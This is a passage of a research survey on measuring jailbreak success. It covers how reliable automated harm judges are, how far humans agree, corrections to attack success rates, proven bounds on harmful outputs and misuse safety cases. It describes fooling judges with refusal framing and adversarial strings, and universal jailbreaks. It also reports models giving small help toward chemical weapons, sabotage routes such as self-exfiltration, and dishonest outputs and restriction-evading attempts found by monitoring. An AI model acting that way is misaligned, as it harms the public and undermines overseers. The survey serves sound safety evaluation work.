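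Precision and recall measure a judge's errors. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are successful attacks, and recall is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags. Low precision makes attacks look stronger than they are, while low recall makes models look safer than they are.

### An audit of hard cases

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels. They put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, to four open models, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to automated searches. People scored 6,642 of the answers on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful.

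To test the judges, the researchers selected 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time. Changing the score above which a judge calls an answer harmful couldn't fix this. Given one harmful and one harmless answer from the same Llama model, a judge called JailJudge scored the harmful one higher only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

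Using several judges didn't help much either, because they made the same mistakes. On some requests the judges agreed almost every time and were usually wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have barely changed.

Mean accuracy was 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, compared with 57% on all 100 (a figure caption in the paper gives 53%). The researchers seem to have chosen these 41 using the same answers from which they calculated accuracy, so part of the improvement may be luck. A test limited to these 41 requests would also leave out the harms that judges find hardest to recognize.

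The audit's main limitation is that people labelled only answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The researchers did this to save time, since most attacks end in an obvious refusal. Their figures therefore describe hard cases rather than all answers. Suppose an experiment produces 10,000 answers, 9,000 of which are plain refusals that a judge always classifies correctly. If the judge is right about only 55% of the other 1,000, its overall accuracy is still 95.5%.

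### Fooling a judge with harmless words

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set, which includes refusals. Three people had labelled each answer, and the majority vote set its final label. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained specifically for this task. The others were small, general-purpose language models given short instructions.

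Gao then added harmless text around the harmful answers that each judge had correctly flagged, without changing the answers. The additions included a polite refusal at the start and a note presenting the text as fiction. The last column shows how often at least one of four such additions changed the verdict to "harmless".

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Verdicts changed by harmless framing |
|---|---|---|---|
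| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 57% of 175 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 83% of 47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 100% of 16 |

A single refusal sentence changed between 39% and 88% of the language models' verdicts. These judges would often record an attack as failed if it made a model apologize before complying. Gao didn't tune the judges' instructions, and larger models may do better. In Wan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o with explicit criteria for harm came closest to the human labels.

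The trained classifier resisted harmless framing but not a stronger attack. Gao used the classifier's published weights to search for short strings that would change its verdict, and succeeded on 21 of 30 answers that it had confidently and correctly flagged. Two people checked 80 answers that had fooled the judges and, after settling five disagreements, found that all 80 were still harmful. In two of the disagreements, the opening refusal had also misled one of the people.

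The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 90% of Gao's answers, but in the March audit its accuracy was as low as 45% for one combination of model and attack. Much of the difference probably comes from which answers people labelled. The definitions of harm also differ: the classifier requires an unambiguous example of the requested behaviour, whereas the audit counted partial compliance as harmful.

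*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found much better results for some judges. The best of six methods, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of answers in one set of 400 and 95.2% in another of 330. The researchers who designed JADES also built the first set, which may have favoured their method. The second set contains no outright refusals, so easy refusals can't explain the high score there. But only 73 of its 330 answers were successful attacks, so a judge that never flagged anything would be right 78% of the time. A judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time on this set, but more than a third of the answers it flagged were not successful attacks.

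Cases that are hard to judge matter most when a model rarely fails. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 answers to one type of attack. All eight agreed on 928 answers, but the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes that a human annotator identified. The choice of judge could also change which model looked safer. The success rate was 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3 under one judge, but 3.5% and 7.7% under another. The human labels showed little difference between the two models. The second judge had wrongly labeled many refusals as successes, mostly in reply to requests about bombs and other weapons.

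### Correcting a success rate

In the March audit, people judged 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or about 22%. (Schwinn and colleagues accidentally swap the percentages and give 78%, but they also report that labels become rarer towards the harmful end of the scale.) StrongREJECT's precision on these answers was therefore about 0.22. A simple correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision:

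corrected rate = reported rate × precision.

With this correction, a reported success rate of 60% becomes 0.60 × 0.22, or about 13%. In one of the audit's comparisons, the correction moved an attack called Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, so it gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success among 100 harmless answers is 63%.

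Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first. If the judge's precision is 0.22 and its errors are independent, the chance that ten flagged answers are all false alarms is 0.78¹⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one is a real success is about 92%. But the judge may misclassify ten similar answers to one request for the same reason, in which case the chance of at least one real success could be close to 22%.

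The correction also leaves out successes that the judge missed. The reported rate times precision gives the share of all answers that are both flagged and harmful, which equals the true success rate times recall. Therefore

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

The true success rate of an attack is the reported rate multiplied by the judge's precision and divided by its recall. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, precision divided by recall is 0.835 / 0.974, or 0.86, so multiplying by precision alone is nearly right. For Qwen2.5-7B it is 0.940 / 0.174, or 5.4, so a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 54%. StrongREJECT's recall can't be calculated from the March audit, because nobody labelled the answers it did not count as successful attacks.

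Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. Suppose a judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. If half of all answers are successes, its precision is 95%, but if only 1% are, it falls to 15%. A precision measured on a weak model therefore doesn't apply to a robust one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this problem by using the judge's two error rates. In terms of attack success, their correction is

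true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate),

where the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags. With the judge in this example, a reported rate of 10% becomes (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. A reported rate of 5% becomes zero, because the judge would report 5% even for a model that never failed.

Correcting a reported attack success rate for the judge's errors works poorly when the judge is close to guessing. A judge that is right 54% of the time on a balanced set has a recall only eight percentage points above its false-alarm rate. The correction divides by this difference, 0.08, so an error of one point in the reported rate becomes an error of 12.5 points in the corrected rate.

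A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used language models to mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the gap between recall and false-alarm rate was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Reusing error rates across models could make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence.

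No correction helps much when failures are very rare. The most robust model in the 2026 agent competition failed in 0.5% of chats. At that rate, a judge that caught every real failure but also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would flag about two harmless answers for every real failure. Somebody would have to read the flagged answers to find the real failures.

### How often people agree

All these calculations treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree too. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 attacks by how well it had made an AI assistant "say something bad". The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For example, two people who each call half of all answers harmful would agree 50% of the time by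 chance. If they agree 75% of the time, halfway between 50% and 100%, kappa is 0.5.

Agreement (kappa) among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on a five-point scale. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55.

Agreement varies widely in newer results. The three annotators of Mu's first set reached 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can give partial credit for near misses. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.80 for ratings of harmful answers. But *DisaBench* (2026), which covers answers about disability, reports an average kappa of only 0.31, and 0.09 for answers expressing pity. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports 0.55 for prompts that the researchers chose because a strong safety filter had misclassified them.

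Judges agree less when more cases are borderline, and attackers often look for borderline cases. Redwood Research's labellers disagreed far more often about attackers' snippets than about ordinary ones, and people had similar trouble with some of the altered digits.

Even moderate disagreement between judges can change a success rate considerably. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and answers. One marked 161 as harmful (15%) and the other 103 (10%). A language model marked 163, and it agreed with the first person more closely than the second person did. An automated judge can therefore match one careful person well and still give a success rate over 50% higher than another's.

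Some disagreement reflects people's values and experience. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts designed to be moderately to highly harmful. Raters with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and those with more education lower ones. But the raters' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation, compared with 27% for the prompts' content.

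### Expert judges

People can also disagree because they don't know enough to judge. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers, without knowledge of weapons or chemistry, could assess instructions for making a bomb or illegal drugs. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who knows how to program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history.

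*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that rewording a dangerous prompt could change its rating in Li and colleagues' data by 100 points, the full range of the scale. This suggests that people were reacting to the wording rather than the danger. But Li and colleagues had deliberately written related prompts to differ in harmfulness, so some of these changes may have been reasonable.

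Experts agree better, but not perfectly. In *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 potentially harmful answers, and their verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.68. Their average scores were 46, 44 and 36 out of 100. An automated judge ranked the answers in a broadly similar order but scored them about 18 points higher on average. The gap was smaller for the answers the experts considered most harmful.

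Expert judgment is also slow. For *SciHazard* (2026), experts checked scientific answers against research papers and patents, then looked for missing steps and practical obstacles. Each answer took 1.47 hours on average, plus 0.62 hours for each round of review. At 1.47 hours each, the 6,642 answers in the March audit would take one expert almost five working years.

### Harm that the text does not reveal

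The labellers in the March audit scored compliance and ignored whether the content would work, so a model that gave useless instructions for a weapon could still get a 5. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model follows its developer's rules, since giving such instructions breaks them even if the chemistry is wrong. But the scores are weak evidence of how much damage an answer could do.

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated judges detect when harmful-sounding answers are wrong. The researchers collected 154 answers in which models gave deliberately inaccurate help instead of refusing. Five existing judging methods counted 57% to 96% of them as successful attacks. The researchers' own method, which splits an answer into steps and checks each one by searching the web, still accepted 42%. They didn't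 check each answer independently, so some may have been more accurate than intended.

They applied their method to answers that four public benchmarks had counted as successes, and it rejected 22% to 51% of the sampled answers from three of them. They also rearranged the steps of ordinary how-to guides into an order that couldn't work. A version of StrongREJECT changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had originally accepted.

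Even an accurate answer may not help a person carry out the task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use leading language models as well as the internet completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

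The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial benefit. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Newer models may also help more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A judge could not have predicted from the models' answers alone how much they would help in a laboratory.

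Judges can also miss harm that looks like good work. If a model writes a useful program with a hidden security flaw, a judge who doesn't find the flaw will call the answer safe. The two audits tested only replies to openly harmful requests, so they couldn't have measured how often judges miss this kind of harm.

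## Proven bounds on the probability of a harmful answer

A language model usually picks each token of its answer at random, using probabilities it calculates from the text so far. It can therefore refuse the same prompt a thousand times and then give a harmful answer. The certificates in earlier sections cover changes to the input. The methods in this section keep the prompt fixed and bound the probability that the model's answer fails a chosen test.

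### Adding up the possible answers

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name that needs the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Developers have these probabilities for their own models, and anyone can get them for a model with published weights.

Suppose a prompt asks for someone's private email address, and an answer fails if it contains the address. For simplicity, each phrase counts as one token.

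1. The first run of the model gives three possible openings: "Sorry" (probability 0.6), "Sure" (0.3) and "Well" (0.1). BEAVER hasn't tested any answers yet, so the probability of passing could be anything from 0 to 1.
2. BEAVER expands the likeliest branch, "Sorry". The model always stops there, and the answer passes. The probability of passing is now at least 0.6.
3. The likeliest open branch is now "Sure". It leads to an answer containing the address (0.2), which fails, and to "Sure, but I don't know it" (0.1), which passes.

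Answers that pass have a total probability of 0.7, answers that fail have 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 belongs to answers beginning with "Well", which are still undecided. The probability of passing is therefore between 0.7, if all the undecided answers fail, and 0.8, if they all pass.

These bounds need no confidence level because BEAVER doesn't sample. Expanding a branch only divides its probability among its continuations, so the bounds never widen, and they are valid whenever the program stops. Expanding the most likely branch first is also the most efficient order. A longer text is never more probable than its own beginning, so any method of this kind that resolves all branches above a given probability must expand the same branches as BEAVER.

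BEAVER normally stops when every open branch has a probability below a set tolerance, such as 0.1%. The bounds may still be far apart, because many small branches can add up. In the paper's example, a tolerance of 8% leaves 33% of the probability open.

### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request from an existing benchmark with instructions meant to encourage bad behaviour. The last column shows the average gap between the lower and upper bounds.

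| Task | An answer fails if | Maximum length | Gap between bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private email addresses | it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the company Enron's emails | 16 tokens | 0.4 to 4.3 points, depending on the model |
| Insecure code | it matches any of 64 rules for insecure C or C++ code | 32 tokens | about 25 points for one model |
| Toxic language | a classifier scores any opening part of it at 0.5 or more for toxicity | 32 tokens | 22 to 39 points, depending on the model |

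A prompt is "risky" if its answers provably fail more than 10% of the time, "safe" if they provably fail at most 10% of the time, and "open" if neither has been proven. One in ten answers to a "safe" prompt could therefore still fail.

On toxic language, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as a sampling method did, with less than a quarter of the computing. On insecure code, it did so 1.2 times as often. On email addresses, the two methods gave almost identical results, but sampling took 13 times as many model runs.

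The figure of 7.6 depends on an unusual sampling method, which is also meant to give a proof and so adds up the exact probabilities of the different answers it has drawn. Toxic answers vary so much in wording that each one adds very little to the total, whereas BEAVER can count a whole branch as failing as soon as its opening is toxic. An ordinary statistical test would often be faster than either. If three of five sampled answers were toxic, the exact binomial bound would put the failure rate above 18% at 95% confidence, which is enough to call the prompt risky. Five answers take at most 160 runs of the model, compared with BEAVER's average of 538 on this task. For three of the five models, more than 60% of the probability went to toxic answers on average, so a test like this would usually succeed quickly. BEAVER's advantage over ordinary statistics is that its bounds have no sampling error.

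Proving that failures are very rare is much harder. Each tenfold cut in the tolerance multiplied the number of runs by five to seven. For one model on insecure code, lowering the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% narrowed the average gap from 39 points to 15. If the gap kept shrinking at its latest pace, it would take more than 30 further tenfold cuts to reach one in 100 million.

The bounds also apply only to short answers, and BEAVER treats an answer that reaches the maximum length as finished. This is reasonable for the code task, where the insecure line should come first, but it would be a serious gap for many other requests. In a test by Nazeri and colleagues, a model answered a question about robbing a bank with several sentences of warnings, which took up at least the first 32 tokens, before describing how robbers do it.

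The bounds also require the model to pick tokens according to its unmodified probabilities. When one model always chose the most likely token instead, the number of "safe" prompts on the code task rose from 53 to 215.

### Proving danger but not safety

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree, but only for failures. They first find a direction associated with harm by comparing the model's internal activity on examples of harmful and harmless answers. Their program then expands branches that are fairly likely and point in that direction. A poor choice of direction makes the search less efficient but can't invalidate the result, because the program computes the exact probability of every failing answer it finds, and the sum of these probabilities can't exceed the true failure probability.

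In the email example, this method could prove that the failure probability is at least 0.2, which would show that the prompt is dangerous. It gives no upper limit, because every answer it hasn't explored might also fail, so it can't prove that a prompt is safe.

The search can find failures far too rare for sampling to detect. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling found no failures on a question about explosives, but the search gave a proven lower bound of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ on the failure probability. If that were the exact value, a billion repetitions of the prompt per day would produce one failure about every 90 years.

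When failures are common, the proven lower bound can be much too low. On a prompt about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, 10% of sampled answers failed, with a binomial interval of 2.7% to 23.5%. With the same budget, the search proved a lower bound of only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models. Their version certified 51 of the 200 cases as risky, while BEAVER certified 92.

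### From one prompt to a distribution

A bound for one prompt doesn't cover paraphrases of it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways that weren't meant to trick the models being tested. For a question about spreading hatred of foreigners, one rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

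To make a claim about many prompts, testers can define a distribution, draw prompts from it at random and calculate bounds for each. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task from thousands of combinations of requests and instructions. In the email address task, BEAVER certified between 145 and 162 prompts as risky, depending on the model. The binomial interval shows, with 95% confidence, that for each model at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in the distribution are risky. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but the results support it only for email addresses. The lowest figures were 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic language.

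This calculation counts open prompts as not risky, which is cautious for proving danger but not for proving safety. For one model on insecure code, 103 prompts were risky, 54 were safe and 143 were open, so the true share of risky prompts in that sample could be from 34% to 82%.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for defining such distributions. A tester describes the possible prompts as a network of linked items. For example, if the items are questions and similar questions are linked, a random path through the network gives a coherent conversation. The program draws its samples independently, as the binomial interval requires.

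Using BEAVER for the individual prompts, Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that the model Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. The 42% is the share of prompts that leak an address more than 10% of the time, so the two figures aren't comparable. By itself, the 42% guarantees only that the average leak probability is at least 4.2%.

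*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) gives an upper bound on risk for a language model combined with a guardrail, a second model that checks each claim as the first one writes it. If the guardrail classifies a claim as unsafe, the system deletes the claim and tries again. The paper defines the risk of an answer as 1 minus the guardrail's own probability that the answer is safe.

The tester measures the average risk on a sample of prompts and calculates an upper bound on the average for the whole distribution. If the average is zero on 500 prompts, the bound is about 0.6% at 95% confidence, as given by the rule of three (3/500). If the average is 5%, the bound is about 7.5%. Kang and colleagues used harmful requests with adversarial endings, and every setting they had certified for a maximum risk of 10% stayed below that limit in testing.

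An average risk of 10% could mean that one prompt in ten always produces a harmful answer, and an attacker would use that prompt. The researchers had also optimized the adversarial endings against the language model without the guardrail. The larger problem is that the guardrail both filters the answers and measures their risk. If it wrongly rates a harmful answer as safe, the system lets the answer through and also records it as low-risk.

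### Estimates without a proof

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare failures on a fixed prompt. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and correct for how much more likely it makes each answer.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each occurrence in the unsafe version's samples then counts as 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, of a failure. The answer should occur about 250 times in 500 of these samples, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the tester instead drew 500 samples from the original model, they would see no failure 95% of the time.

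Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can be too low if the unsafe version of the model rarely gives some kinds of harmful answer that the original gives.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier studied rare failures on random prompts. They used very small models, with one to four layers, and prompts made of independently chosen tokens, such as random English words. A "failure" meant the model predicted one particular next token, so no judge was needed. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

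Their error score penalizes underestimates more heavily, giving 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Importance sampling had the lowest errors. A second approach, which extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, was less accurate but still better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in this second approach because importance sampling has to find prompts that cause the failure, which sometimes can't be done. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same set-up to test a newer method that also works on internal activity.

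In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each prompt in a small test is to produce a given behaviour, then forecast the highest such probability among the many more prompts seen in large-scale use. Their formula assumes that the negative logarithm of this highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

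For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Reducing it by a third again gives 6.1, a probability of about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts. Reducing it by a third once more gives about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

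Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 90,000 prompts, made from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (geometric mean), and 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in use, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

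In most of these tests, the researchers forecast the probability that the model will produce a specific sentence or keyword, because the model's own probabilities give this directly. That makes the forecasts easy to check, but a model can word dangerous instructions in many other ways.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often a model gives extremely long or repetitive answers, using only the model's replies. The method works in stages. For example, it could find the length that a tenth of answers exceed, generate more prompts that produce answers at least that long, and repeat. After three stages it would reach the longest 0.1% of answers (0.1³).

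Eshra and colleagues report results with as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts are artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, and the results changed with the choice of that model. They caution that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### The bound depends on the failure test

Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen test. The true chance of a harmful answer is at most the proven limit on answers that fail the test plus the chance of a harmful answer that passes it. Searching the tree gives only the first of these two numbers. If the proven limit is 1% and harmful answers that pass the test make up another 2% of all answers, the total chance of a harmful answer could be as high as 3%.

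Nazeri and colleagues used word lists to judge answers in most of their experiments. For a prompt about robbing banks, the list included "gun" and "tunnel". A refusal that mentions the prison sentence for carrying a gun would fail this test, while useful advice about disguises could pass.

A classifier can take context into account, but someone has to choose its threshold. In an earlier experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues raised the toxicity threshold from 0.4 to 0.8, which reduced the number of prompts counted as risky for one model from 243 to 201, out of 318. The proofs are valid at either threshold.

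Nazeri and colleagues also allow for human moderators, who could recognize harm that a word list misses. Using them on a large scale would be impractical, because BEAVER's toxicity trees had an average of 3,418 nodes per prompt and the classifier checked every one, so 300 prompts required about a million judgments per model. BEAVER also requires a test that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and people's verdicts can vary.

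People may also change their minds about whether an answer is harmful as they read on. "You should give me all your savings" sounds harmful until the sentence continues "is a typical line from a scammer". The method of Nazeri and colleagues assumes that an answer stays harmful once any part of it has failed the test, and Kang and colleagues make a similar assumption. The assumption always holds when the test is a list of forbidden words, but not always when it is human judgment.

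A test's false alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful questions and scored them with StrongREJECT. In the March audit, people considered most of the answers flagged by this judge to be harmless. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge flagged at least one answer to 74% of the questions. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 could account for most of these. The actual rate may be lower, since the judge flagged at least one answer to only 18% of the questions for another model. But an estimated failure rate of one in a million is unreliable if the judge raises false alarms more often than that.

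Wadhwa and colleagues found another problem when they tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. One model often drafted code that passed the security test, but BEAVER certified its final answer as risky in 49% of these cases. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line, so the test had approved unfinished code, though the mismatch could look like deception.

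### Every possible prompt

A guarantee for every prompt must bound the failure probability of the worst one. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹ possible prompts of just ten tokens, and BEAVER takes about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks, so it can't check them all. Checking a random sample can bound the share of prompts with a high failure probability, but it can't show that there are none.

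Jones and colleagues come closest to addressing the worst case, since they forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt instead of the average risk. But they consider only the riskiest of a stated number of random prompts, and an attacker can search for one that random sampling would almost never produce. Erase-and-check covers every allowed addition to a harmful prompt that its filter recognizes, but it certifies only that the filter will reject the prompt. None of these methods bounds the probability of a harmful answer for every prompt an attacker could write.

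## From robustness results to a safety case about catastrophe

A developer who can't bound the probability of harm for every prompt still has to decide whether to release a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how red-teaming could inform that decision. Its hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, would be a real help to someone planning large-scale harm. The safety case has to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold, such as a set number of deaths per year.

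The attackers in this threat model have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if it takes more than two weeks. The safety case does not cover governments or well-funded groups.

### Turning red-team hours into risk

Specialists write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered along the way. Red-teamers try to get answers, in any order and any wording, and the developer scores each answer against one from the assistant without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results give a curve of how many requests they got answered in a given time. The developer doesn't ban red-teamers' accounts during the test, but adds the time they would have lost to each ban. A second team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks. Combining the curves gives E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

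Extra hours deter attackers only if they run out of time or patience, so specialists also estimate how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, so

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q),

where p is the probability of success after the given time. The developer averages this probability over the times that novices would spend, then multiplies by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant gives the risk that the assistant adds. (The printed formula subtracts the risk with the unguarded assistant instead, apparently a misprint, since the result could then never be positive.)

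Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten attempts a year, novices make one request a day, and evading the safeguards adds two days per request. Work that would take 30 days without the safeguards then takes 90.

| Time a novice will spend | Share of novices | Success without the assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
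| 90 days | 40% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10% | 2% | 11% | 3% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.32 successes per year, or about one every three years. The guarded assistant adds 0.03, or about one every 33 years. The result is sensitive to the red team's measurements. If evasion took one extra day per request instead of two, and the success rate rose steadily between the times in the table, the guarded assistant would add 0.09 successes per year, three times as many.

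### What could defeat the estimate

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this calculation. They acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can make each one conservative enough to avoid underestimating the risk.

| Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in under two weeks. | A more capable assistant shortens the work to days. |
| The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year. | A publicized attack inspires imitators. |
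| Attempts are independent. | Novices share jailbreaks or results. |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. | Its help also makes an attack cheaper or more destructive. |
| Safeguards don't change which requests novices make, or their order. | Novices ask only for what gets past the filters and find the rest elsewhere. |
| Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more. | Software agents make use of thousands of requests a day. |

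The case also depends on the test requests representing what novices would ask, and on the red team being more skilled than novices on average. It assumes that the assistant could push risk above the threshold only through novices using one particular route to harm, and that nobody removes the safeguards. The evidence for many of these premises is expert judgment. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data to check that judgment against, and Clymer and colleagues describe their own model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

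A published universal jailbreak would cut the evasion time to almost nothing for everyone. In the invented example, the added risk would rise from 0.03 to 0.32 successes per year. The developer therefore keeps the red team working after release and gives it money to buy jailbreaks on black markets. The developer also promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards to check whether a month is soon enough. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. A month would be too long for a harm that takes only a few days, and they leave such harms as an open problem. The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. The developer also has to notice the failure. Anthropic's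 bounty programme, for example, missed a universal jailbreak of the company's two-stage filter that outside experts found.

### What developers have published

Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the simpler one, the developer argues that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. Once a model has them, the developer has to base the case on its safeguards, as Clymer and colleagues do.

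Anthropic's risk reports address a different danger, sabotage, in which a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argues that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage. The report excludes threats in which people's deliberate misuse plays a central role, so Anthropic doesn't need to convert red-team hours into a misuse estimate.

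A February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 considered eight routes to catastrophic sabotage, including poisoned training data and a model copying itself to outside servers. According to the military news site SOFX, Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Much of its confidence came from the model's similarity to earlier ones, which had been widely used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. But in tests described in the same report, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons (Axios, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, 2026).

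A record of ordinary use has an advantage over red-teaming because it is large and comes from real conditions. But it covers only earlier models, and only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. It would also be weak evidence in a safety case about misuse, since a new jailbreak can make years of safe use irrelevant.

### A billion queries a day

If a model passes a million tests without a failure, the rule of three says only that its failure rate is below three per million, with 95% confidence. At three failures per million, a service that answers a billion queries a day would have 3,000 failures a day. To show at the same confidence level that the chance of even one failure in a year is below 1%, the developer would need about 110 trillion tests without a failure, which is as many queries as the service handles in 300 years.

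Similar arithmetic applies to monitoring after release. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs and attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01%. At a billion outputs a day, these limits would still allow up to 2,000 dishonest outputs and 100,000 attempts to get around restrictions.

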